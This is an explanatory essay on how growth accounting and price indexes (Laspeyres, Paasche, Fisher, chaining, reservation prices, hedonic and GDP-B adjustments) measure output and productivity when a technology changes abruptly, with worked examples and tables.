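# How growth accounting measures productivity when technology changes abruptly

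## What growth accounting calculates and what it assumes

Growth accounting divides the growth of an economy's output between the growth of its inputs, mainly capital and labour, and a remainder. Economists call the remainder total factor productivity (TFP) and often read it as a sign of technical progress. Statistical agencies publish these accounts every year, and economists use them to judge how much a new technology, such as computing, has added to growth.

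Economists developed growth accounting in a period of slow change. GDP per person in the United States has grown by around 2% a year for 150 years, as Jones (2022) notes in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. At that pace, most prices, quantities and income shares change little from one year to the next, and the formulas of growth accounting depend on these changes being small. If a powerful technology spread through the economy in a year or two, choices of method that hardly matter in ordinary times could determine the result.

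### What GDP counts

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services an economy produces in a given period, usually a quarter or a year. A good is final when its buyer does not use it up in making something else for sale. *Fundamental Concepts* (2019), a handbook chapter from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), gives the example of a car, whose price already covers the tyres the car maker bought. Adding the tyre plant's sales would count the tyres twice, and adding the sales of rubber to the tyre plant would count the rubber three times. In 2007, US sales at all stages of production came to $26.2 trillion, while GDP was $14.5 trillion.

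Statisticians can calculate GDP by adding up spending on final goods, the incomes that production generates, or the value that each industry adds to the materials and services it buys. In principle, all three methods give the same total. Growth accounting depends on this because it takes output from the spending side and the weights on capital and labour from the income side.

GDP is also a flow, covering only production within the period, so a rise in the price of existing shares or houses adds nothing to it. BEA's *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2021) lists housework, do-it-yourself projects and the care of family members among the activities GDP excludes, along with illegal trades, for which no data exist. GDP also omits the work of charity volunteers, according to BEA's *GDP Education* (2020). Statisticians impute a price for a few things that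 nobody sells. The largest American example is the rent that homeowners would have earned by letting their houses.

Government services mostly have no market price either, so they enter GDP at what they cost to provide. Because statisticians measure this output by its inputs, it can show little or no productivity growth even if schools and government offices become more efficient. For that reason, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the official productivity figures, leaves general government out of its business-sector measures, as it explains in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of its handbook of methods.

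Nominal GDP includes goods, including new technologies, at the price buyers pay, even when they would have paid far more. For example, a pill that added decades of healthy life would enter nominal GDP at its selling price.

### Nominal GDP, real GDP and productivity

Nominal GDP values each period's output at that period's prices, so it can rise because the economy produces more or because prices go up. Real GDP is an index that tracks only quantities. BEA (2026) calculates most of its real series by dividing nominal values by a related price index, the deflator. If spending rises from $100 billion to $105 billion while the deflator rises by 2%, real output has grown by 105/102 − 1, or about 2.9%.

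Most of the difficulties arise in this division. Spending on a product leaves records, but the overall changes in quantity and price "cannot be observed directly in the economy", as BEA puts it. Statisticians have to construct both, using an index formula that combines cars, haircuts and surgery into one number. They also have to decide how much better this year's goods are than last year's, because the accounts treat an improvement in quality as an increase in quantity. For example, a laptop that does more for the same price should count as a larger quantity.

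Growth accounting then uses real output to calculate two productivity ratios. Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. In the US nonfarm business sector, it rose by 2.1% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It can rise because technology improves, or because workers have more machines or better training. Total factor productivity (TFP) is real output divided by a combined index of capital and labour, so extra machines raise it only if output grows faster than the index.

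### The growth-accounting equation

The equation starts from a production function, a rule that gives the output obtainable from any quantities of inputs. Let Y be real output, K capital, L labour and A the level of technology:

Y = A × F(K, L)

Adding capital or labour moves the economy along the function F. A rise in A shifts the whole function, and because A multiplies F, it raises output by the same proportion whatever the mix of capital and labour.

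For small changes, the growth of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts. That gives

ΔY/Y ≈ ΔA/A + a × ΔK/K + b × ΔL/L

where Δ means "change in". The number a is the elasticity of output with respect to capital, the percentage by which output rises when capital alone rises by 1%; b is the same thing for labour.

Nobody observes a and b. Economists infer them from incomes by way of an assumption about markets. A competitive firm goes on hiring until one more hour of work brings in just what it costs. If the hourly wage is W and the price of output is P, the last hour must therefore yield W/P units of output. Multiplying by L/Y turns that yield into an elasticity: b = WL/PY, which is labour's share of total income. The same argument with R, the rental price of capital, gives a = RK/PY, capital's share. If doubling both inputs also doubles output, a property called constant returns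 to scale, the two elasticities sum to 1. Writing α for capital's share, the equation becomes

output growth = α × capital growth + (1 − α) × labour growth + TFP growth

Statisticians can estimate every term except the last, which they find by subtraction.

If an economy's real output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and hours by 1%, and the income shares are 0.35 for capital and 0.65 for labour, then capital contributes 0.35 × 4 = 1.40 percentage points of growth and labour contributes 0.65 × 1 = 0.65. Together they account for 2.05 points, and the remaining 0.95 points are TFP growth. The table shows this example beside the figures for 2025 in BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026).

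| Growth in one year, % | Worked example | US private nonfarm business, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Real output | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Capital input | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Labour input | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Capital and labour combined | 2.05 | 1.7 |
| TFP | 0.95 | 0.8 |

The last column is off by a tenth of a point because of rounding. The 2025 figure is close to the 1987 to 2025 average of 0.9% a year.

Subtracting the growth of hours from both sides of the same equation gives a breakdown of labour productivity growth. In the example, output per hour grows by 3 − 1 = 2%. Capital deepening, an increase in capital per hour worked, contributes 0.35 × (4 − 1) = 1.05 points, and the remaining 0.95 points are TFP growth, as before.

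### From Solow to the official accounts

Robert Solow published this derivation in 1957. Economists had calculated residuals before him. Crafts (2008), in *Solow and Growth Accounting*, traces the practice to Jan Tinbergen in 1942, and by the mid-1950s Solomon Fabricant and Moses Abramovitz had already found that growth in inputs explained very little of the recent rise in American output per hour. Solow added the production function, which let economists interpret the residual as a shift in what the economy could produce from given inputs. He estimated that technical change accounted for seven-eighths of the rise in US labour productivity between 1909 and 1949.

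Later work reduced that fraction by measuring the inputs more carefully. Edward Denison counted a better-educated workforce as more labour, and in his 1962 study the residual fell to a little under half of labour productivity growth. In 1967, Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches used a finer index of capital services and a correction for education, which reduced estimated American TFP growth for 1945–65 from 1.6% a year to 0.1%. The two estimates differ only in how the inputs were measured, which is a good reason for caution in reading any TFP figure as the pace of invention. Boppart and Li (2021), in *Productivity slowdown*, still call the residual by its old nickname, the "measure of our ignorance".

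The official method keeps Solow's framework and much of this refinement. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) introduced its first such measures for detailed industries in 1987 and its annual chain-weighted index of industry output in 1995 (BLS 2011). It now weights each input by its share of costs, averaged over the two years being compared, and multiplies the yearly results into a chain. In each detailed industry, it sorts workers into 192 groups by age, sex, education and type of employment, so that an hour from a highly paid group counts more than an hour from a low-paid one.

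Capital's weight in the equation is harder to measure and is partly an estimate. Firms mostly own the machines they use, so there is usually no market rental price to observe. *Office of Productivity and Technology* describes how the bureau calculates one from depreciation, taxes and a rate of return. In many industries, the bureau derives that rate from the income left over after other costs.

### Four assumptions, and what sudden change does to them

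The derivation assumes competitive markets. *Invariance Properties of Solow's Productivity Residual* (1990) tested this assumption jointly with constant returns to scale. If both hold, a change in demand for an industry's products should not affect its residual. In many industries it did, and the paper attributed this mainly to market power and increasing returns. Sudden technological change makes the problem worse, because a firm that alone controls a powerful new technology can charge far more than its product costs to make.

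Growth accounting also assumes that each input's share of income equals its effect on output and stays close to that value over the period. Changing these assumptions can greatly alter the estimate. For the United States in 1835–1890, the standard formula gives TFP growth of 0.24% a year. Abramovitz and Paul David argued that capital and labour were poor substitutes in that era and that new techniques favoured the use of capital. Crafts builds those properties into the calculation and gets 0.9%, nearly four times as much. If machines took over a large part of human work within a few years, income shares could change so much that neither the old nor the new shares described the transition.

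The equation also assumes that the quantities are correct. A good that did not exist last year has no price from that year to compare with today's price in the deflator.

Finally, the changes must be small, because the formula is a first-order approximation that assumes output keeps changing at its initial slope. Suppose that capital grows by 4%, its share is always 0.35, and labour and technology stay constant. Output is then multiplied by 1.04 to the power 0.35, a rise of 1.38%, which is close to the formula's 1.40%. If capital instead grows tenfold, output rises by 124%, but capital's contribution under the formula is 0.35 × 900 = 315%. Measured TFP therefore falls by 191 percentage points, even though technology has not changed. The official index uses logarithmic changes and would get this case right, but only because the share stayed at 0.35 throughout. When the shares also change,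 averaging the starting and ending shares is again an approximation, and its accuracy depends on how shares and inputs moved between the two dates.

### Why errors in output end up in TFP

Growth accounting calculates TFP growth by subtraction rather than measuring it directly, so any error in real output growth changes TFP growth by the same amount, provided the measured inputs stay the same. Errors in input growth have a smaller effect because they are multiplied by the input's share. In the worked example, overstating capital growth by one percentage point would lower TFP growth by 0.35 percentage points.

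The price index is the most often suspected source of error. A 1996 estimate by Michael Boskin and colleagues, which Crafts cites, implied that overstated inflation lowered measured American growth by about 0.6 percentage points a year. In the worked example, correcting for this raises output growth from 3% to 3.6% and TFP growth from 0.95% to 1.55%. TFP growth rises by more than three-fifths, although the correction would look minor in the inflation figures.

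A constant error matters less for comparisons over time because it lowers measured growth by the same amount every year. American TFP growth fell from 1.82% a year in 1996–2004 to 0.45% in 2005–2019, and some economists wondered whether statisticians were missing the gains from new digital products. To explain the fall, the understatement of annual growth would have had to increase by more than a percentage point. Boppart and Li surveyed the research on measurement and judged that explanation unlikely. Their judgment applies to a period of gradual change, however, and an abrupt improvement in technology could make the error jump from one year to the next.

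### The order of the steps

Statisticians first choose the prices at which to weigh quantities against each other, a choice that matters a great deal when one good becomes very cheap. They then bring new and greatly improved goods into the index, and a longevity pill would be the hardest of these to include. Next, they add up industries using weights given by Hulten's theorem. Finally, they divide the growth of output between capital, labour and TFP. Anyone who uses a growth rate to infer the speed of an AI takeoff, the period in which AI's effects on the world go from modest to overwhelming, is therefore relying on a number that depends on these choices.

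## Choosing the prices when one good becomes very cheap

To calculate real output, statisticians weight the quantity of each good by its price, which they can take from either the start or the end of the period. When one important good suddenly becomes very cheap, the growth rate calculated with one set of prices can be several times the rate calculated with the other.

*What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (Wentworth 2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with an economy that makes only apples and brass. A new technique cuts the price of brass by 90%, and people buy five times as much. The price and quantity of apples stay the same.

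| | Apple price | Apples | Brass price | Brass | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | $1.00 | 3 | $1.00 | 3 | $6.00 |
| Year 1 | $1.00 | 3 | $0.10 | 15 | $4.50 |

### Four ways to calculate the same growth

The Laspeyres index values both years' quantities at the old prices. Let p be a price and q a quantity, with the year as a subscript, and let Σ mean "add up over all goods":

Laspeyres = Σp₀q₁ / Σp₀q₀ = (3 × 1 + 15 × 1) / (3 × 1 + 3 × 1) = 18 / 6 = 3.00

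The Paasche index values the same quantities at the new prices:

Paasche = Σp₁q₁ / Σp₁q₀ = (3 × 1 + 15 × 0.10) / (3 × 1 + 3 × 0.10) = 4.50 / 3.30 = 1.36

Output triples by one formula and grows by 36% by the other. Neither contains a mistake. Landefeld and Parker, in *Preview of the Comprehensive Revision of the National Income and Product Accounts*, announced BEA's present method in 1995. In a note printed with their article, Jack Triplett treated each year's prices as equally valid and proposed averaging the two results. Economic theory favours the geometric mean, which gives the Fisher index, named after the economist Irving Fisher:

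Fisher = √(Laspeyres × Paasche) = √(3.00 × 1.36) = 2.02

A Fisher price index is calculated the same way, with quantities as the weights. BEA's *Estimating Methods* (2023) shows that the Fisher price index multiplied by the Fisher quantity index always equals the ratio of new to old nominal spending. In the brass economy, spending falls to 0.75 of its old level and the price index falls to 0.371, so the quantity index is 0.75 / 0.371, which is again 2.02. With Fisher indexes, deflating nominal GDP therefore gives the same number as valuing quantities at constant prices, although Wentworth's post presents them as different procedures.

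For comparisons over many years, BEA calculates a Fisher index between each pair of adjacent years and multiplies the results. If Fₜ is the Fisher index between years t − 1 and t, the chained index is

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁ × Fₜ

so growth of 2% and then 3% gives 1.02 × 1.03 = 1.0506, or 5.06% over the two years.

As the steps of a chain become very short, the Laspeyres, Paasche and Fisher formulas converge on the Divisia index. This index calculates the growth rate of real output by multiplying the growth rate of each good's quantity by the good's share of spending, then adding the results. Suppose the price and quantity of brass both change at constant percentage rates through the year. Brass's share of spending then falls from a half to a third, averaging 0.415 over the year. Since the quantity of brass rises fivefold and that of apples stays the same, output rises to 5 to the power 0.415, or 1.95,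 times its old level.

### Computers and the change of 1996

Until 1996, BEA valued the output of every year at the prices of a single base year. This fixed-weight method is easy to explain, and the real components of GDP add up exactly to the total. But buyers tend to shift towards goods that become relatively cheaper, so the goods whose quantities grow fastest are often those with falling prices. An old base year gives those goods too much weight. Fixed weights therefore overstate growth after the base year and understate growth before it, an error called substitution bias.

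According to Landefeld and Parker, the bias was small enough to ignore for a long time. Swings in food and energy prices first made it noticeable in the 1970s, and computers then made it serious. Steindel's *Chain-weighting* (Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 1995) reported that the price index for computers and office machinery fell by an average of 11.0% a year between 1985 and 1995, while real spending on them rose by 20.9% a year. Each time BEA moved the base year forward, computers received less weight and estimates of past growth fell. The move from 1982 to 1987 prices lowered estimated average annual growth for 1982–88 by 0.3 percentage points.

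*A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (Whelan, 2000) uses different base years to calculate how fast the US economy grew in 1998. The last row gives the chained figure.

| Prices used | US real GDP growth in 1998, % |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 37.4 |
| 1980 | 18.8 |
| 1990 | 6.5 |
| 1995 | 4.5 |
| Chained | 3.9 |

The quantities are the same in every row. At 1970 prices, the computers of 1998 are valued so highly that their growth dominates total growth. The true spread between rows is probably wider, because Whelan grouped goods more coarsely than BEA does.

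A fixed-weight series also tends to accelerate even when nothing in the economy speeds up. Jones (2002), in *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data*, imagines consumers who always spend half their income on computers and half on oranges. Computer output grows by 10% a year, and orange output stays constant. At fixed prices, computers make up a growing share of the total, so measured growth rises towards 10%. Chained growth stays at 5% a year because each good's share of spending stays at one half. Whelan (2001), in *A Two-Sector Approach to Modeling U.S. NIPA Data*, found the same pattern in the American figures. At 1992 prices, GDP growth rose from 5.2% in 1997 to 6.6% in 1998, while the chained series grew by 3.9% in both years.

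Steindel gives a more basic reason for using current prices. A factory can make widgets or computers from the same materials and labour, and in 1995 the two products sell for the same price. If the owner switches from widgets to computers, the value of the factory's output does not change. But real GDP measured at 1987 prices would rise, because computers cost more than widgets in 1987.

With chaining, real components no longer sum to real GDP. Whelan shows how easily this can mislead, using the example of computers, whose real output grew by about 60% a year in 1996–98. Subtracting that output from real GDP makes it appear to have added 1.7 percentage points to annual growth, but the correct calculation gives 0.6.

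The System of National Accounts, the international handbook for these statistics, also prefers chained indexes for long series. It recommends the chained Fisher index first and accepts chained Laspeyres quantity indexes as an alternative. The two give similar results when change is gradual. In the brass economy, annual Laspeyres links would give growth of 200% for the year, while Fisher links would give 102%.

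### Why a larger jump widens the gap

Each row of the table below divides the brass revolution into a different number of steps of equal percentage size and chains the results. The economy starts and ends in the same place in every row.

| Links in the chain | Laspeyres | Paasche | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.36 | 2.02 |
| 2 | 2.45 | 1.59 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 2.04 | 1.87 | 1.95 |
| Very many | 1.95 | 1.95 | 1.95 |

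The Laspeyres result exceeds the Paasche result by 120% with one link, by 25% over the first link of the two-link chain, and by under 1% over the first link of the ten-link chain. The gap depends on the price change multiplied by the quantity change, so halving both reduces it to about a quarter.

The Fisher index is within about 4% of the smooth path in the brass example, but it does much worse with a larger jump. Suppose that brass becomes a thousand times cheaper between two measurements and that people buy a hundred times as much. The Laspeyres index is then 50.5 and the Paasche index is 1.10. Their geometric mean, the Fisher index, is 7.4, while the smooth path gives 3.3. Averaging two numbers this far apart is only a convention, and the data for the two dates provide no evidence that the result is close to the truth.

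More frequent measurement helps only if the technology takes several periods to spread. BEA calculates quarterly links but then adjusts them to agree with the annual indexes. For completed years, one or two annual links therefore still cover a technological revolution that runs from one spring to the next winter.

### Path dependence and chain drift

The smooth path was an assumption, and the chained index depends on the path even when prices and quantities start and finish at the same values. If the price of brass falls to $0.10 at once and buyers take months to find uses for it, the fall adds nothing to real output while quantities stay the same. All the extra brass then enters at $0.10, and the index ends at 1.36 even with daily links. If long contracts instead hold the price at $1 while production expands, and the price falls to $0.10 afterwards, the index ends at 3.00.

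The final level of the index depends on the route the economy takes as well as on the start and end points, a property called path dependence. The figures for year 0 and year 1 alone do not show which route the economy followed, and in this example the routes give final levels that differ by a factor of more than two.

A chained index can show growth even when prices and quantities have changed and then returned to their starting values, a problem economists call chain drift. Wentworth (2024), in *Some Unorthodox Ways To Achieve High GDP Growth*, constructs an extreme case with two goods, A and B.

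| Year | Quantity of A | Quantity of B | Price of A | Price of B | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | $1 | $10 | |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | $1 | $10 | 5.05 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | $10 | $1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | $10 | $1 | 5.05 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | $1 | $10 | 1.00 |

Year 5 is identical to year 1, yet the chained index is 5.05 × 5.05 = 25.5 times its starting value. An index with fixed prices would have returned to that starting value.

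The example assumes that buyers switch from a basket of mostly A to one of mostly B in year 2 and make the opposite switch in year 4, each time giving up a basket they could still afford. Nobody with stable tastes would do both. The example therefore proves that drift is possible, but its result of 25.5 is a poor guide to the size of drift in official figures. However, tastes and habits may well change during a technological upheaval, so drift would be hardest to rule out then.

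### Does real GDP track the goods that changed least?

Wentworth's 2021 post extends the apples and brass example to economic history, arguing that real GDP growth "mostly tracks production of goods which aren't revolutionized". American real GDP is only about six times its 1960 level, although an ordinary desk now holds devices that would have cost a fortune in 1960 if anyone could have made them. Wentworth supposes that the price of a transistor has fallen by a factor of a trillion. At 1960 prices, the transistors on one modern chip would be worth billions of dollars. At recent prices, all the transistors that existed in 1960 would be worth almost nothing, so the growth in their number over the following decades adds little to real GDP. The post concludes that the smoothness of real GDP growth is weak evidence about how smooth an AI takeoff would be.

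The argument is strongest for a series that values all past output at recent prices, but even there "mostly" is too strong as a general rule. In Wentworth's example, apple output does not change, so the 36% growth at new prices comes entirely from brass, the revolutionised good.

Chaining weakens the claim further, because it values each year's growth at that year's prices. It counts a transistor made in 1965 at about its 1965 price. A good's weight in a chained index depends on its share of spending, which a falling price does not by itself reduce. Brass loses weight in the example because its price falls tenfold while its quantity rises only fivefold. If people had bought ten times as much, brass would have kept half of all spending, and real output would have risen by a factor of 3.16. If they had bought twenty times as much, its weight would have grown.

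In the United States, durable goods, which include computers, cars and machinery, became steadily cheaper relative to other output from the late 1950s. Whelan found that their share of nominal business output nevertheless had no trend over 50 years and was about a fifth. In Whelan's model, technical progress in making durable goods accounts for 58% of long-run growth in output per hour, including the effect of cheaper equipment on investment. That figure depends on the model, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that real GDP mainly reflects the goods that changed least. The same is true of the 0.6 percentage points that computers alone contributed to annual growth of 3.8% in 1996–98.

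Wentworth knew that BEA chains its figures and, after trying the method, judged that it gave a similar long-run picture. In the comments on the post, Wentworth defended the claim mainly for goods whose price falls by more than their consumption rises, and the arithmetic supports this narrower claim.

### Why a lower price can deserve a lower weight

In a reply to the post, Ege Erdil objected to the assumption that a falling weight is a fault. A buyer keeps buying a good until one more unit is worth only its price. When transistors were expensive, people used them for the most valuable tasks. Now that they are cheap, people use additional ones for much less valuable tasks, so the low price correctly measures what one more transistor is worth.

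Erdil gives 2058-vintage wine as an example of a good that becomes cheap but deserves little weight. Nobody can produce it today at any price, and in 2058 its cost will fall to an ordinary level. This would hardly make anyone better off, even though it would rank among the greatest revolutions in history if judged by the size of the fall in cost.

The formal argument begins with a person whose wellbeing, or utility u, depends on the quantities c₁, c₂ and so on of the goods consumed. Over a short time, utility changes by the change in each quantity multiplied by the marginal utility of that good, meaning the gain from one more unit:

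du/dt = Σ (∂u/∂cₖ) × (dcₖ/dt)

Now divide both sides by the marginal utility of good 1. If people choose freely among goods at market prices, the ratio of two marginal utilities equals the ratio of the two prices. With pₖ as the price of good k in units of good 1, this gives

(du/dt) / (∂u/∂c₁) = Σ pₖ × (dcₖ/dt)

The right-hand side is the change in real GDP at current prices. The left-hand side is the change in utility, measured as the extra amount of good 1 that would have raised utility by the same amount. Over a short interval, real GDP therefore weights each improvement by its value to buyers, so a good transformed by new technology needs no special treatment.

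The derivation is much less helpful over decades. Dividing the last equation by nominal GDP, N, again in units of good 1, turns it into a growth rate:

growth of real GDP = (du/dt) / (N × ∂u/∂c₁)

To calculate the total change in utility from growth rates, we need to know how the denominator changes as people become richer. Prices do not contain that information because they show only the ratios between marginal utilities. Squaring utility would leave every ratio the same, so two people could make identical purchases at identical prices while their lives improved by very different amounts. A price index therefore cannot measure how many times better life has become since 1960.

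A weaker result holds if the denominator depends only on u. This condition is met by all homothetic preferences, under which spending shares may change with relative prices but not with income. Erdil tentatively identified it with Cobb-Douglas preferences, a special case in which people spend a constant fraction of income on each good. N × ∂u/∂c₁ equals Σ cₖ × ∂u/∂cₖ, the gain in utility from a small, equal percentage increase in every good, and under homothetic preferences this gain is the same for all baskets that are equally good. If prices always match such preferences, the Divisia index no longer depends on the path. A doubling of real GDP then means that people are as well off as if they had twice as much of everything, though it still does not show how much happier that makes them.

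### What is left of the claim

Wentworth answered that the price of the last unit is a poor guide to the importance of the earlier ones. The first smartphones would have been worth far more to some buyers than the billionth is to anyone, but a calculation at today's price values them all alike. Erdil's derivation does not contradict this, since it covers only small changes. In an October update to the post, Wentworth accepted that old prices are no better as a measure of wellbeing, but defended them as a way to show how strange the future would look to someone living today. At 1960 prices, the growth figure is enormous because people in 1960 would have found a laptop astonishing, though they would not have paid as much for the hundred-millionth laptop as for the first.

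In the official American series, a good transformed by new technology can drive growth for decades if people keep spending on it. But if its price falls faster than its quantity rises, its weight in the growth calculation shrinks, and later growth depends increasingly on everything else.

Wentworth is also right that it is impossible to tell from the GDP curve alone whether a technological revolution has taken place. In the computers-and-oranges economy, real GDP grows by 5% a year because half of the economy grows by 10% and the other half does not grow. An economy in which every industry grows by 5% produces the same curve. Distinguishing the two economies requires the prices and quantities of individual goods, which the accounts include but total GDP does not show.

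The case for chaining also depends on prices changing gradually. Transistors became cheap over decades, so BEA could weight each year's progress by prices close to those that buyers faced. If the same fall in price took place between two annual measurements, a single link would cover all of it, and the formulas would differ as widely as shown above. If a product was not on sale in the first year, statisticians must estimate its price for that year, p₀, before they can use the Laspeyres or the Fisher formula.

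## Bringing a new or greatly improved good into the index

Statistical agencies usually leave a new good out of the deflator until they have prices for it in two periods. After that they treat it like any other good, starting from the first price they recorded. Spending on the good enters nominal GDP at once, but its arrival does not lower the deflator, so real GDP never includes what buyers gained when it became available.

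About half of online sales in 2014–2017 went to products that had not existed a year earlier, according to an estimate by Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow cited in *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Diewert and colleagues, 2022). Most of these were presumably small variations on older products, so the index missed little benefit from each. It misses much more when a good is both unlike anything before it and cheap from the start.

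### The reservation price

In 1940, the economist John Hicks proposed using the lowest price at which nobody would have bought a good as its price for the period before it existed (quoted in Diewert and Feenstra 2022, *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*). Economists now call this the reservation price. Once it replaces the missing price, the usual index formulas work again.

Suppose people spend $100,000 a year in total and the prices of existing goods do not change. A new good appears. Nobody would buy it at $100, but each dollar off that price sells one more unit. If it enters at $90, people buy 10 units and spend $900. If it enters at $10, they buy 90 units and again spend $900. In both cases, spending on existing goods falls to $99,100, the deflator stays the same, and measured real growth is zero.

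Buyers gain much more at the lower price. Their gain, called consumer surplus, is what they would have been willing to pay minus what they paid, or the area of the triangle between the demand line and the price. At $90 it is ½ × 10 × $10 = $50, and at $10 it is ½ × 90 × $90 = $4,050.

Now put Hicks's $100 into the formulas as last year's price. For the good that enters at $10:

Laspeyres = (99,100 + 90 × 100) / 100,000 = 1.081

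Paasche = (99,100 + 90 × 10) / 100,000 = 1.000

Fisher = √(1.081 × 1.000) = 1.040

Real growth is 4.0% instead of zero. For the good that enters at $90, the same calculation gives 0.05%. The Fisher result is close to the surplus triangle, which is 4.05% of spending, because the average value of a unit along a straight demand line is halfway between the reservation price and the selling price. With a curved demand line, the Fisher result could differ much more from the surplus.

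| Entry price | Units bought | Spending | Surplus missed | Surplus missed per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | 10 | $900 | $50 | $0.06 |
| $50 | 50 | $2,500 | $1,250 | $0.50 |
| $10 | 90 | $900 | $4,050 | $4.50 |
| $1 | 99 | $99 | $4,900 | $49.50 |
| $0 | 100 | $0 | $5,000 | undefined |

Spending on a new good is therefore a poor measure of how much the accounts have missed. As the price falls from $50 to zero, spending also falls to zero, while the missed surplus quadruples.

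### Estimating a price that nobody has paid

The difficulty is finding the reservation price. Hausman (1996), in *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*, estimated one for Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, a breakfast cereal that General Mills launched in 1989. He used 137 weeks of supermarket checkout data from seven American metropolitan areas to estimate how demand for each brand responded to its own price and its rivals' prices. Extending the brand's demand curve to zero sales gave a reservation price of $7.14 a pound, about twice the average selling price of $3.48. The implied surplus was $78.1 million a year, or 31 cents per American.

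About a quarter of cereal sales came from brands introduced in the previous ten years. If those brands, like the new kind of Cheerios, had reservation prices of about twice their selling prices, the official price index for cereal was about 25% too high. Hausman lowered this estimate to 20% because a company that owns several similar brands can raise the prices of the old ones when it adds another.

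Prices in the data varied by around 50%, so no shopper had faced a price of $7.14, and that figure depends on the assumed shape of the demand curve beyond the observed prices. Hausman made a more cautious calculation by extending a straight line from the actual price, using the curve's slope at that point, which put the reservation price between $5.55 and $5.94. This estimate is a lower bound as long as the true curve bends outwards from the line.

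Timothy Bresnahan, in a comment printed with Hausman's chapter, doubted the estimated slope of the demand curve. Hausman used prices in other cities as a sign of costs to separate changes in cost from changes in demand, assuming that shifts in demand in one city were unrelated to those in another. A national advertising campaign would break that assumption by raising demand everywhere. The estimated demand curve would then be too steep and the estimated consumer surplus too large.

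Robert Feenstra's method, published in 1994, avoids estimating a reservation price. It assumes that buyers have a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily they switch between products when relative prices change. Let λ₀ be the fraction of last year's spending that went to goods sold in both years, and λ₁ the same fraction for this year. Then

corrected price index = matched price index × (λ₁ / λ₀)^(1/(σ − 1))

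If new goods take 10% of this year's spending and no old goods have disappeared, λ₁ is 0.9 and λ₀ is 1. With σ = 3, the correction multiplies the price index by 0.9^½, or 0.949. Buyers would have needed 5.4% more income to be as well off without the new goods. The next table, from figures in Diewert and Feenstra, compares this gain with the gain from a linear demand curve that has the same slope at the selling price.

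| Elasticity of substitution | Gain by Feenstra's formula, % | Gain with a straight demand line, % |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Feenstra's formula needs only spending shares and one elasticity, so an agency could apply it to thousands of products. But it implies an infinite reservation price, meaning that some people would buy the good at any price, and it treats every pair of products as equally close substitutes. On Hausman's cereal data, a model of this kind gave about three times as much surplus. Diewert and Feenstra compared the formula with a more flexible model, using sales of frozen orange juice in one Chicago-area shop. When two new varieties appeared, the formula gave a gain of 0.83% and the flexible model gave 0.13%.

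The formula also fails for some of the goods that matter most. It gives a finite gain only if σ is greater than 1, and that gain grows without limit as σ approaches 1. In the straight-line example, a 1% price rise at $10 reduces sales by only 0.11%, so no value of σ that fits this response gives a finite gain. Buyers respond so little because most of them value the good far above its price.

### Improved goods and the price of light

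Many new products are better versions of old ones, so agencies have to separate changes in quality from changes in price. The simplest way is the matched-model method, which compares the price of an identical model in both periods. It works if old and new models sell side by side and the difference in their prices reflects the difference in quality. If a laptop twice as fast replaces last year's model at the same $1,000, there is no matched price to compare, and treating the two as the same product would show no change in price despite the faster speed.

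Hedonic regression estimates what a new product would have cost in an earlier period from how prices then varied with product characteristics. Suppose a new $1,000 laptop is twice as fast as last year's $1,000 model, and that doubling the speed raised the price by 41% among last year's laptops. The new laptop would have cost $1,410 last year, so its price of $1,000 counts as a 29% fall. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) apply a related idea to AI in *Measuring the AI Economy*, where they track the price of access to models at a fixed level of performance.

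A hedonic regression can price an increase in an existing characteristic, but there is no data for pricing a new one. Smartphones kept gaining new features. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, this prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from making hedonic adjustments for smartphones in the American consumer price index until January 2018. Britain's statistics office had started making them in 2011. Bresnahan pointed out that hedonic methods also treat the new product as a perfect substitute for a larger amount of the old one, which leaves out any surplus from its being different.

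This limit hardly matters for lighting, the service Nordhaus (1996) studied in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* Light from a candle is much the same as light from a bulb, so Nordhaus could price the light rather than the devices, from Babylonian times to the present. Our World in Data's *Hours of work required to produce 1,000 lumen-hours* (2019) reproduces the series up to 1992. A lumen is a unit of visible light, and an old 60-watt bulb gives off 1,000 lumen-hours in a little over an hour.

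Relative to this true price of light, traditional price indexes overstated the rise in price since the beginning of the nineteenth century by a factor of between 900 and 1,600. The error averages 3.6% to 3.9% a year from 1800 to 1992. Conventional methods can track the price of candles, then lamp oil, then electricity, but they miss most of the gain each time households switch from one to the next.

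Light is a small part of household spending, so even this error would barely change total growth. How much the error matters depends on how many other services have a similar history, which the study of lighting alone cannot show. Few of those services have a single characteristic that a physicist can measure.

### Free goods and GDP-B

A good that enters at a price of zero has no spending share, so Feenstra's formula assigns it no gain. It can even lower GDP by replacing something people used to pay for. Brynjolfsson (2025) gives the example of photography in *GDP-B*, a conference presentation. People took about 80 billion photos in 2000 and 1.6 trillion in 2021, while the cost of a photo fell from around 50 cents to nothing. Sales of film, and later of digital cameras, dropped out of GDP.

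GDP-B, where the B stands for benefits, adds an estimate of this missing value. Brynjolfsson and colleagues start with m, the extra income that households would need to be as well off without the free good. For a good that is new this year,

GDP-B growth factor = (this year's nominal GDP + m) / last year's nominal GDP / deflator

In the straight-line example at a price of zero, m is $5,000 and GDP-B grows by 5%, while Hicks's method gives 4.9%. The two results are close whenever the reservation price is about twice the average surplus per unit, as it is on a straight demand line.

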